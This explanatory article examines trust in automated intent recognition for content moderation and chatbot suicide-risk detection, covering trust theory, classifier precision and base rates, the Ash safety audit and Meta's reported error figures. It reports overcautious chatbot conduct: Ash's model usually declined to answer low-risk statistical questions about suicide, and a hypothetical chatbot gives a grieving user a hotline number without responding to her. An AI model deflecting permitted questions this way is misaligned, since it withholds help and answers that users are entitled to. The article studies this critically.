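# Trust in AI systems that interpret what people say in content moderation and mental health support

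## What it means to trust a system that interprets what you say

Social media companies and chatbot makers use automated systems to infer what people mean or plan from their words and the surrounding context, a task called intent recognition. A moderation system estimates whether a post threatens or demeans someone. Software that checks chatbot conversations estimates whether a message points to a risk of suicide or a plan to do harm. The result may be a removed post or a suspended account. It may also be a refusal, in which a chatbot declines, openly or in effect, to engage with what the user asked, or a crisis referral, which urges the user to contact a crisis line, a clinician or another person. Research on whether people trust these judgements draws heavily on older work on trust between colleagues and on how pilots and plant operators deal with automatic controls.

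In 2023 the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on three posts about abortion. Gizmodo reported that Meta's automated screening for "hostile speech" had taken all three down. At least two were sarcastic. One of them, which Anderson quoted in the *Michigan Star*, described a bill as so pro-life that "we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion". The writer was sarcastically attributing those words to the bill's supporters. The Board found that none of the three posts threatened anybody.

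In a hypothetical case, a woman whose brother died in the spring tells a chatbot that she can't imagine the rest of her life without him. The chatbot misclassifies her grief as suicidal intent. It replies with a crisis line number and a suggestion that she talk to a professional, but doesn't mention her brother. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the training behind such replies. The company trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line.

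### False alarms and misses

Both cases are false alarms because the system judged a harmless statement dangerous or against the rules. A miss happens when the system judges a dangerous or rule-breaking statement harmless, so a real threat stays online or a chatbot keeps chatting as usual with someone in danger.

The two errors harm different people. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) concerns four posts that Meta removed as threats and later restored. One came from a user in Italy who had suggested playing football with Mussolini's head, after performers at an art event had done so with a replica of Franco's. The user protested that this was a "friendly antifa comment". The decision doesn't say whether software or a person originally judged the post a threat. These removals harmed the speakers. In the same decision, the Board repeats an earlier request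 that Meta also measure how often it fails to catch threats against human rights defenders. Those failures harm the person threatened, who may never learn that a system checked the message and let it through.

A company can trade missed dangers for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold, the score above which the system acts. But it can't easily eliminate false alarms, because so few messages involve real danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that raise concerns such as suicidal thinking "extremely rare".

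### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Definitions of trust usually start from a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. For a system that interprets what people say, trust is then a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the system's judgement in the expectation that it will serve them well.

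The word "willingness" matters because holding an attitude carries no risk in itself. A person takes a risk only by acting, such as by posting the sarcastic remark or typing the sentence about her brother. In the 1995 model, people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Reliance is what a person then does with the system's output, such as following its advice or disclosing more. People can rely on a system without trusting it, and they can also trust a system they never use.

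Mayer and colleagues trace trust partly to the person's general propensity to trust and partly to three qualities they perceive in the other party:

- **Ability** is skill in some particular domain. The question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete, they argue, until someone adds "to do what?" A user may trust a chatbot with a spreadsheet and doubt that it can tell grief from suicidal intent.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
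- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. Consistency alone won't do. Someone who thinks a platform's rules exist to shield politicians from ridicule won't credit it with integrity, however evenly it applies them.

A perceived lack of any one of them can weaken trust. The model also predicts that integrity matters most at the start, when people know the other party mainly by reputation, and that benevolence matters more as they see how it treats them.

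Trust concerns how users perceive a system, and they can be quite wrong about its trustworthiness. Trustworthiness here means the qualities of the system itself (its accuracy, fairness and honesty) that would justify trust.

The model is awkward to apply to software because it covers parties who seem to act of their own volition. Mayer and colleagues point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the rain. This leaves open whether a hate speech filter is more like a colleague or the weather. The most influential answer comes from two engineers, Lee and See. *Trust in automation* (2004) accepts that a machine has no intentions, but argues that it embodies those of its designers and that people tend to read motives into sophisticated machines anyway. Lee and See therefore recast the model's three qualities as performance, process and purpose. Performance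 is what the automation does and how reliably it does it, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it. A user whose post disappears has direct evidence about performance, but must infer process and purpose from notices, published rules and gossip.

Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by a person's beliefs about the automation. Trust combines with the person's perceived workload, perceived risk and confidence in doing the job alone to form an intention to rely on the automation. The person may still not act on that intention, for instance if there is no time to switch the automation on. People who do rely on it see how it performs, and this informs their beliefs about it. Someone who distrusts it and leaves it off may never find out that it has improved.

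Calibration is how closely trust tracks the system's actual reliability. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See called the latter "distrust", but Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust" for language models because it draws attention to what over-cautious users lose. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how far differences in capability are matched by differences in trust, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of the system as a whole. If a filter interprets English insults well but Amharic political idiom badly, a user who trusts it moderately with both might look well calibrated on average while trusting it too little in English and too much in Amharic.

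### Who does the trusting

At least four groups depend on moderation systems and chatbots' safety checks, each for different things, so it makes little sense to ask whether people in general trust them.

The speaker depends on the system to interpret their words as they meant them. False alarms hurt the speaker most and are also the errors they notice. They get no notification about the many posts that the system read correctly and left alone.

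Someone who reports abuse wants the system to recognise a threat and act on it. For this person, missing a real threat is worse than flagging a sarcastic post, and a threshold set high to protect sarcastic posters may look like indifference.

People seeking help from a chatbot have more at stake than a deleted post. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had turned to chatbots during a mental health crisis and found that 44% had used them to vent, while 26% said they did not want to burden another human. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 21.3% said they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease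 and had nobody to watch him during a hospital admission. If a system reads a message from someone in that position as a danger sign, it may raise the prospect they came to a chatbot to avoid. Yet most participants who had received suggestions of professional or crisis support thought that AI should give them. Of those who had received generic or repetitive replies, 64% said AI should not respond that way. The woman in the invented case might not have minded the number if the chatbot had also answered her.

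The human reviewer sees what the system or the platform's interface shows them, and has to trust that this fragment is the part that matters. In the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a user had spread a political poem over several images in one Instagram post. Meta's moderators assessed only one image, which contained slurs, and so missed the context that made sense of it. Of the four, the reviewer is most like the operators Lee and See had in mind. They warn in their review that operators who have several tasks and a highly reliable machine tend to overlook its failures, while operators who only monitor the machine catch almost all of them.

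### How the speaker differs from an operator

In the standard cases in the automation literature, a trained person watches a machine that exists to serve their own goals, and trust helps them decide when to take over by hand. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

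According to Lee and See, operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves, and tend to choose manual control when they trust themselves more. A speaker whose words a system interprets can't take over from it. Someone who makes a joke is about as confident as anyone can be about what it meant, but if the system misreads it, they can only appeal.

Knowing one's own intent makes false alarms easy to detect. The grieving woman knows at once that the system has misread her, whereas a ship's crew may need a day to discover that a display is wrong. But knowing what they meant doesn't always tell people whether the system was wrong. A rule against threats may depend on how other people would understand the words. One of the four restored posts said that the leader of Eritrea "should be eliminated", which Meta first treated as a violation and later read as a call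 for his removal from office. People can also be mistaken about their own danger. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 27.7% gave as a reason for using AI that they hadn't thought their concern serious enough for professional help, and some of them were probably wrong.

These systems also differ from other automated systems in how much choice they give people. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) separates decision aids, where a user can accept one piece of advice and reject the next, from systems such as self-driving cars, where the user must decide whether to trust the whole system. People subject to content moderation have less choice than users of either, since they can decline it only by leaving the platform. With chatbots, the lack of choice is less obvious. Varadarajan and colleagues note that people disclose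 distress to the same general-purpose systems they use for writing and everyday questions, without first choosing a mental health tool. They may not have thought of themselves as submitting to a risk assessment. Lee and See observed a similar problem in workplaces, where people are often "thrust into relationships with automation" and have to form trust before they have a track record to base it on.

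Finally, the system can punish the speaker. An autopilot that works well benefits the pilot, but a moderation system that works well for the platform and, with luck, for its users in general may still take a post or an account from the person it is judging. This puts the system's benevolence in doubt, and better accuracy doesn't fix that. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". The boss is perfectly predictable, so nobody brings bad news. A filter that reliably removed every post containing the word "kill" would be predictable in the same way, but it would be odd to say that users who learned to write around it trusted it.

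### Why a score and a behaviour can point in different directions

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used both methods. Participants rated how far they trusted an AI system and whether they believed its information was correct. They also played a game in which each received 100 points, convertible into money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, the AI decided how much to send back, and the number of points sent served as the behavioural measure of trust. The two measures can differ, since a person could believe everything the AI told them about history and still send it nothing, particularly as the researchers had told participants that the AI would try to maximise its own points.

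Outside the laboratory too, people can rely heavily on an AI they doubt. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who rated human teachers as more trustworthy than AI but avoided asking them for help out of embarrassment or fear of judgement. The same students doubted the AI and used it constantly. One who called it "terrible at math" said that at two in the morning it was the only option. The sample is very small, and the students' reliance on AI was self-reported. But the much larger survey by Varadarajan and colleagues fits the pattern. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person, selected by 62.4%, while only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Some of these people evidently had a trusted person available and went to the chatbot anyway.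 Heavy use in this group is therefore poor evidence that users think the system judges them accurately.

Lee and See also cite experiments showing the opposite mismatch, in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were then more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that someone may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them, and that neither the rating nor the agreement shows whether they can tell its good advice from its bad. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) concludes that a high or low trust score can't by itself establish good judgement. That also requires knowing whether the person's trust changes with evidence about performance and whether their actions match the risk of the task.

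A single score also hides variation within one person. A participant in Ryser and colleagues' study reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter and "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be right. Respondents also may not separate the concepts as neatly as the questionnaires do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in Britain evaluate an AI's assessments of skin lesions, case by case. Participants struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy.

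Most researchers still measure trust by asking people about it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in humanlike robots and virtual characters, counted 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that included behaviour. In five of those seven, the participants never interacted with a live agent. More behavioural data would help, but its value is limited in content moderation, because a user who keeps posting after a wrongful removal may have forgiven the platform or may stay because all their friends are on it.

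## How systems infer intent from a statement, and how often they are wrong

Whether somebody trusts a moderation system or a chatbot too much or too little depends on how often it is wrong. Companies use two main designs to infer intent. In one, a separate classifier, a program that only sorts text into categories, checks each message. In the other, the language model talking to the user also interprets what the user means. Some products use both.

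### A separate classifier

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, such as thousands of posts marked as threats or as harmless. It then handles a new message in roughly these steps:

1. It turns the text into numbers. Many classifiers use an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. From those numbers it computes a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the message resembles the examples labelled dangerous.
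3. It compares the score with the threshold that the company has chosen.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the system acts. It may delete the post, show the user a crisis line number or put the message in a queue for a human reviewer.
5. Where there is a reviewer, that person upholds or reverses the judgement.

A platform can apply several thresholds to the same score. For illustration, it might automatically delete posts scoring above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest alone. A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such posts are real threats. Developers have to check that separately by counting the real threats in a sample of posts with that score.

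### A language model that interprets the conversation

A chatbot's language model receives the conversation so far, along with its developer's instructions, and produces a reply. Often it gives no score, so its interpretation shows only in the reply, which might be a hotline number or a question about the user's dead brother. Without a score, there is no threshold to adjust. A developer who wants fewer needless referrals has to retrain the model or reword its instructions, then test whether the change broke anything else.

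This design has two advantages over a classifier that checks one message at a time. The model can use the earlier messages and ask the user what they meant.

Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, checks for risk in two ways. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash's conversational model offers crisis resources when it detects risk, while an independent classifier monitors the user's messages. The classifier's first stage is tuned to catch as much as possible, and a slower second stage filters out false alarms. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. Because the classifier doesn't see the chatbot's replies, the banner can appear during a calm conversation about something that happened years ago.

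One Ash user made up a private code, with shapes and symbols for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, and later wrote only in that code. The classifier didn't flag these messages because they didn't explicitly mention self-harm or suicide. The conversational model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

Language models don't always judge the same text the same way. Stamatis and colleagues used a second language model to search conversations with Ash for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and ran it four times on each conversation. In a batch of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, it flagged 576 at least once. It flagged 318 of those, more than half, in only one or two of the four runs.

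### Why the words don't settle the intent

Some invented examples show how harmless statements can resemble harmful ones. A woman who asks in a post whether she should report a threat to the police may quote the threat in full. The sarcastic posts about abortion posed a similar problem. A lesbian who calls herself a dyke in her profile uses the same word that a stranger shouted at her that morning. In Britain, "I could murder a curry" means that the speaker would love a curry. A patient in palliative care jokes that at least she needn't renew her passport, and a classifier might score that as a plan to end her life. Euphemism causes the opposite error, in which a system misses a real warning. "I won't be a bother to anyone after the weekend" contains no alarming word, but a friend who read it would be worried enough to call.

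A system that receives only the words of a post can't tell a joke from a serious statement when the wording is identical. Suppose a thousand people post the same sentence, 900 as a joke and 100 seriously. A classifier gives every post the same score, so it either flags them all and is wrong 900 times, or flags none and is wrong 100 times. More training won't help it tell them apart. It needs information from outside the sentence, such as earlier messages or the post it replies to, and collecting that means monitoring people more closely.

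Even experts who can read the whole conversation sometimes disagree about risk. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of five licensed psychologists who labeled 662 simulated conversations for risk of self-harm or harm to others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.79 for whole conversations but only 0.60 for individual messages. When at least two psychologists found risk in a conversation, they agreed on the message where it began 61% of the time.

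Disagreement among psychologists affects how accurate a system appears. Areias and colleagues counted a message as risky if at least one psychologist thought so. By that standard, 84% of their system's warnings about harm to others were correct. When they required a majority, only 55% of the same warnings were correct.

### Why most flags can be wrong in a good system

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all users or statements that truly belong to the category.

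OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For example, a hypothetical classifier might screen a million users with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

- The million includes 1,500 people who show these signs. The classifier catches 1,350 of them and misses 150.
- The other 998,500 don't show them. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of this group, or 9,985 people.
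- It therefore flags 11,335 people in all, and 1,350 of those flags are right. Precision is about 12%.

As a formula:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

This classifier correctly clears 99% of the people who show no signs, yet it is wrong about seven of every eight people it flags, because people who show no signs far outnumber those who do. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 90% of real cases, it would need a specificity of almost 99.9%.

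Whether 12% is acceptable depends on what the system does with the result. It may be fine if the system only adds a phone number to an otherwise attentive reply, but it would be far too high for banning accounts.

The same classifier would be more precise in a group where more people are at risk. If 1% of users were at risk, its precision would be about 48%. The language model judge in the Ash audit had similar precision at that base rate. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians who didn't know the judge's verdicts found signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm in six, or 1%. The judge had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others, so its precision was 55% and its specificity 99.2%. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15%. A company that tests its classifier among mental health patients and then deploys it to the general public should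 expect this kind of drop in precision.

### Moving the threshold

The table quantifies the trade-off between misses and false alarms at three settings of one classifier. It is based on the same million users as the example and on assumed but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99.9% | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |
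| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Low | 98% | 95% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 450 more people, with about 20 extra false alarms for each additional person caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches another 120, with more than 330 extra false alarms for each. Statistics can't determine whether this is worthwhile, because that depends on how much a needless flag harms the person who receives it.

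Staffing can also determine where the threshold for flagging is set. For the September conversations, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians any conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of four runs, unless Ash's own classifier had already caught it. That produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep up with. For the December batch, the researchers required flags in at least three of the four runs, and the number of conversations for review fell from 276 to 68. The stricter rule probably missed little of importance. In September, Ash failed to offer proper crisis resources in three conversations, and the judge had flagged each of them in at least three runs, so the stricter rule would have kept them.

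### What the Ash audit measured

The audit covered 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, drawn at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The judge searched all of them. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged but Ash's classifier had not, and decided whether it contained any risk and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. A third psychologist settled disagreements. No clinician reviewed the conversations that the classifier had also flagged, since it would already have triggered the banner.

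| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier, not reviewed | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No proper crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The combined design worked as intended. The conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, all of which the classifier had missed. The table also shows that the classifier alone caught at most roughly 85% of the risky conversations that the judge found, even if all 456 of its unreviewed flags were right.

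Stamatis and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.38%, or three out of 800 conversations. This understates how often risky conversations went without help, because the 800 include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk and 456 that nobody reviewed. Dividing by the 80 confirmed cases gives 3.75%, but that is too high, because those were cases the classifier had already missed. If all 456 unreviewed conversations were risky, the rate would be three out of 536, or 0.56%. The true rate for conversations that the judge flagged is between 0.56% and 3.75%.

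The second figure, 0.50%, comes from the random sample of 600 conversations, which the researchers added because the judge might also have overlooked people in danger. Clinicians found no misses in that sample. When a study finds no failures in *n* cases, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate at 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.50%. This is an upper limit on misses as a share of all conversations, including the 594 in the sample that contained no risk.

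The limit is less strict than it sounds because only about 1% of the conversations were risky. If Ash had missed 0.50% of all conversations, it would have missed about half of the people at risk. The sample contained six such cases, and Ash offered resources in all six. That is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

All three known misses concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, and the chatbot did not plainly ignore the user in any of them. One involved an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a session. In another, the user promised to contact someone, but the chatbot gave no hotline number. The third user received crisis resources a week before the missed conversation and again three days after it. This user left glowing feedback, saying that the urge to self-harm had gone after the conversation. The auditors counted it as a miss even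 though the user's trust had, if anything, grown.

The audit provides little evidence about false alarms, because any needless banners would be among the 456 conversations that the psychologists skipped or those the judge never flagged. The audit also counted a case as handled if the user received crisis resources, so a chatbot that ended every reply with a hotline number would have had no misses. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline.

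Another test in the same paper suggests that Ash's model is very cautious. The researchers asked it and several general-purpose models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Four of the questions were about statistics or policy, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, and clinicians had rated them very low risk. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 answered these four directly every time, while Ash's model did so about 5% of the time. It usually steered the conversation towards the user's feelings or getting help. That might suit an app whose users are often distressed, but it would frustrate a student writing an essay.

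The audit also left out users who hadn't agreed to share their data, and conversations of fewer than three messages. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth. None of this makes the counts wrong, and few developers have published anything comparable from real conversations. But outsiders can't check the labels, because the transcripts are private.

### Do fewer misses have to mean more false alarms?

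With one classifier and one set of inputs, reducing missed cases generally means more false alarms, and vice versa. A better system can reduce both, for example by adding a second check. The low-threshold classifier in the table catches 1,470 of the 1,500 people at risk but wrongly flags 49,925 others. If a slower second check confirms 95% of the real cases and rejects 90% of the false alarms, the combined system catches about 1,397 people, misses 103 and wrongly flags about 4,990. It misses fewer people than the middle setting and produces half as many false alarms, with a precision of 22%.

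The second check can't recover cases the first stage missed, so the first stage has to be tuned to catch nearly all of them. The second check also helps less if both stages misclassify the same jokes.

Areias and colleagues built and tested one such system. Almost all of them work for Sword Health, the company behind it. A small classifier, tuned to miss as few risks as possible, assesses each message together with the conversation so far. If it flags a message, a larger language model decides whether the risk is real, and typically rejects metaphor, exaggeration, academic discussion and accounts of past events with no sign of current danger. If the larger model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for its next reply. In ambiguous cases, the instructions tell the chatbot to ask for clarification before it escalates to a step such as referring the user to a crisis line.

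In the test, a language model simulated 200 patients based on public mental health posts, and two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B, talked with them. Each conversation ran normally until the system first confirmed a risk, then continued in two versions, one with the safety instructions and one without. Psychologists rated how the chatbot handled the risk in each version.

| | Without the safety system | With it |
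|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat: response too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5-chat: response too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B: response too weak | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B: response too strong | 6.5% | 8.1% |

Weak responses fell sharply. Excessive ones rose by a point or two, which is within the margin of error for both chatbots. So a chatbot can respond more firmly without often going too far, at least when someone really is at risk.

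But the psychologists rated only conversations in which at least one of them had found risk, so their ratings leave out any harm from intervening with someone who was fine. In the study, the system caught 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. If those rates held at OpenAI's base rate of 0.15%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The real figure would probably be better than that, because the safe conversations in the test were also based on mental health posts, while most people use chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding recipes or working on spreadsheets. On a public set of single messages, the system wrongly flagged only 2% of the safe ones, but its sensitivity was also slightly lower, at 88%. The study's 92% precision for detecting any risk doesn't indicate how precise the system would be in ordinary use, because about two thirds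 of the conversations used to measure it were risky.

The system also flagged the danger late in about 35% of the risky conversations, at least one message after the first psychologist did. Late flags still count as successes in the sensitivity figure, but by then the user has already received a reply that did not take the danger into account.

### What Meta reports, and what it leaves out

Meta claims to have reduced both errors at once. In November 2026 it told the *Guardian* that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). The claim is plausible, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports even larger gains for adult sexual solicitation, where the AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60%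 fewer mistakes.

Neither source gives the number of posts tested or the human reviewers' error rate, and without that rate we can't tell how large a reduction "13% fewer" is in absolute terms. If reviewers were wrong about 10% of the posts they acted on, the AI would be wrong about 8.7%, but if they were wrong about 2%, its rate would be about 1.7%. Meta also hasn't disclosed who decided what counted as a mistake, or how the results varied by language and type of rule. The type of rule could matter, since solicitation for sex is much easier to define than sarcasm.

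Meta publishes its precision, which its *Precision* (2025) defines as the estimated percentage of the content Meta acted on that broke the rules. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, it was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

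Meta also describes the 2025 result in a more flattering way, as less than 0.1% of all content removed in error. Both descriptions are accurate, but this one divides the mistakes by everything people posted rather than by everything Meta removed. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of every hundred billion would still be 100 million wrongful removals. The error rate can also jump without warning. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

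Precision above 90% is much higher than the 12% in the worked example, and Meta could reach it only by leaving alone more than 99.9% of harmless content. But the figure is an average over all kinds of rule-breaking, so it doesn't show how often a removal for hate speech or threats is correct. It also combines human and automated decisions.

Precision also does not measure how much rule-breaking content a system misses. The closest figure Meta publishes is prevalence, an estimate of how common such content remains. Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence estimates depend on how samples are labeled, and several of Meta's rose in late 2025 largely because the company had changed how it trained its reviewers. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would also use AI to measure prevalence. If that AI overlooks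 the same kinds of content as the moderation system, the estimates will leave out some of the misses.

Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) puts the AI share of Meta's content review at 50%. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, describes the figure more narrowly, as the share of requests for human review that language models have taken over. Meta had already automated many decisions before that, so people probably make well under half of all decisions. The 90% in Hutchinson's title is a target for the end of 2026, which The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes as a share of the review workload for specific content formats. People still usually handle appeals, and Meta says they make the final decision when someone appeals the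 loss of an account.

Some Meta employees doubt that the systems are ready. They told the *Guardian* that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removes posts it shouldn't. These employees are anonymous and aren't neutral, since they have watched colleagues lose their jobs, but Meta isn't neutral either. The company replies that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages, but this doesn't show how accurate the new systems are in each language. The employees' complaint could be true even if Meta's average is correct. For example, if 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in English and the AI cut those by 20%, total mistakes would fall by 13% even if mistakes in every other language rose by half.

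## What people expect before the system makes a mistake

Hardly any users know these error rates. Someone who posts on a platform or confides in a chatbot for the first time has not seen its past judgements, so they have to form an expectation from cues such as the word "automated" in a removal notice, the company's reputation or how fluently the chatbot writes. Most experiments isolate one cue, the label. Researchers show all participants the same decision or reply, tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine, and compare the ratings.

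### The machine heuristic

The label can have an effect because people already have ideas about machines. One is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are accurate and unbiased. Its negative form is assuming that machines can't grasp nuance. The communication researchers Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar argue in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) that some users apply the positive shortcut to automated systems and others apply the negative one.

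One person can also hold both. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item questionnaire to measure the heuristic and identified six descriptions that indicate it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Fair" and "rigid" can describe the same behaviour. A filter that treats everyone identically looks fair to a user who has seen moderators play favourites, and rigid to one who quoted a slur to complain about it.

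The shortcuts that machines are consistent and that they miss nuance are both reasonable descriptions of a classifier, but they fit machines that follow fixed rules better than language models. In the Ash audit, the language model that searched for risk often gave different results from one run to the next, while Ash's conversational model correctly interpreted a user's private code. A user who relies on these shortcuts could be wrong about both the consistency of such a system and its grasp of nuance.

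Two other terms describe people's preferences without explaining them. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does better, and algorithm appreciation is the opposite preference. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, cite earlier evidence for both and note that people penalise algorithms more heavily than humans for mistakes. That part of aversion arises only after a mistake, so it can't explain how people feel about a system they have never seen fail.

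### When the moderator is a machine

In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) showed 676 people posts that contained hate speech or suicidal ideation. They told participants whether AI, a human or both had classified a post, and whether it had been flagged. Some participants got no insight into the classification, some got an explanation, and some could add their own terms to a list of words that the system used. The experiment had 18 combinations of conditions, with about 38 people in each.

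Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that, on average, participants trusted the AI moderator as much as the human one. It also reports that trust was higher when the AI label made people think of accuracy and objectivity, and lower when it made them think of a machine's inability to make subjective judgements. The equal averages may hide two groups who disagree. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest preference for humans. With roughly 225 people per type of moderator, an experiment would miss a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about four times in ten.

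Letting people add words to the list raised their trust, which Molina and Sundar attribute to a greater sense of agency. But a sense of agency isn't evidence that the system is accurate. A word list is a crude way to look for suicidal intent even after users have improved it, so a person who trusts the system more because they added three words may be moving towards overtrust.

Participants in that experiment judged other people's posts in isolation. In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) created a setting closer to ordinary use. Nearly 400 people agreed to try out a new social network for food pictures and to log in at least twice a day for two days. The other users were bots. Each participant saw one bot harass another in a comment that was either plainly abusive or ambiguous, and saw that AI, other users or an unnamed source had moderated it.

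Participants trusted the decision less, and thought the system less accountable, when AI had moderated the comment. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that participants doubted the AI more only when the comment was ambiguous. When the harassment was clear, they trusted all three sources of moderation about equally. Participants didn't rate the AI as less fair or objective, and they felt they understood the process equally well whoever had moderated.

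This doubt is reasonable, because a system that sees only the words makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous comments. People who trust it less on those comments are better calibrated than people who trust it equally on all comments. But human moderators also struggle with ambiguity, as the disagreements among the psychologists in Areias and colleagues' study suggest. Participants in the simulated network gave other users the benefit of the doubt without evidence that those users had judged the comment better than the system.

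Gonçalves and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant read a post containing profanity or hate speech, then saw a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a staff member (John, Joost or Pedro, depending on the country) or an algorithm called ModerHate. One version of the notice gave no specific reason, another linked to the community guidelines, and a third named the offence.

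The researchers found no significant overall difference in trust, fairness or legitimacy, although they had expected people to trust the algorithm less. When the notice gave no specific reason, estimated trust in the algorithm was 0.07 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference well within the margin of error. Because the sample was large, this is much better evidence of a small or absent difference than the equal averages in Molina and Sundar's experiment.

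The type of post affected fairness ratings far more than the type of moderator, so people seem to have judged mainly whether the post deserved removal. Americans rated removing hate speech 1.24 points fairer than removing profanity. The difference was 1.13 points in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal.

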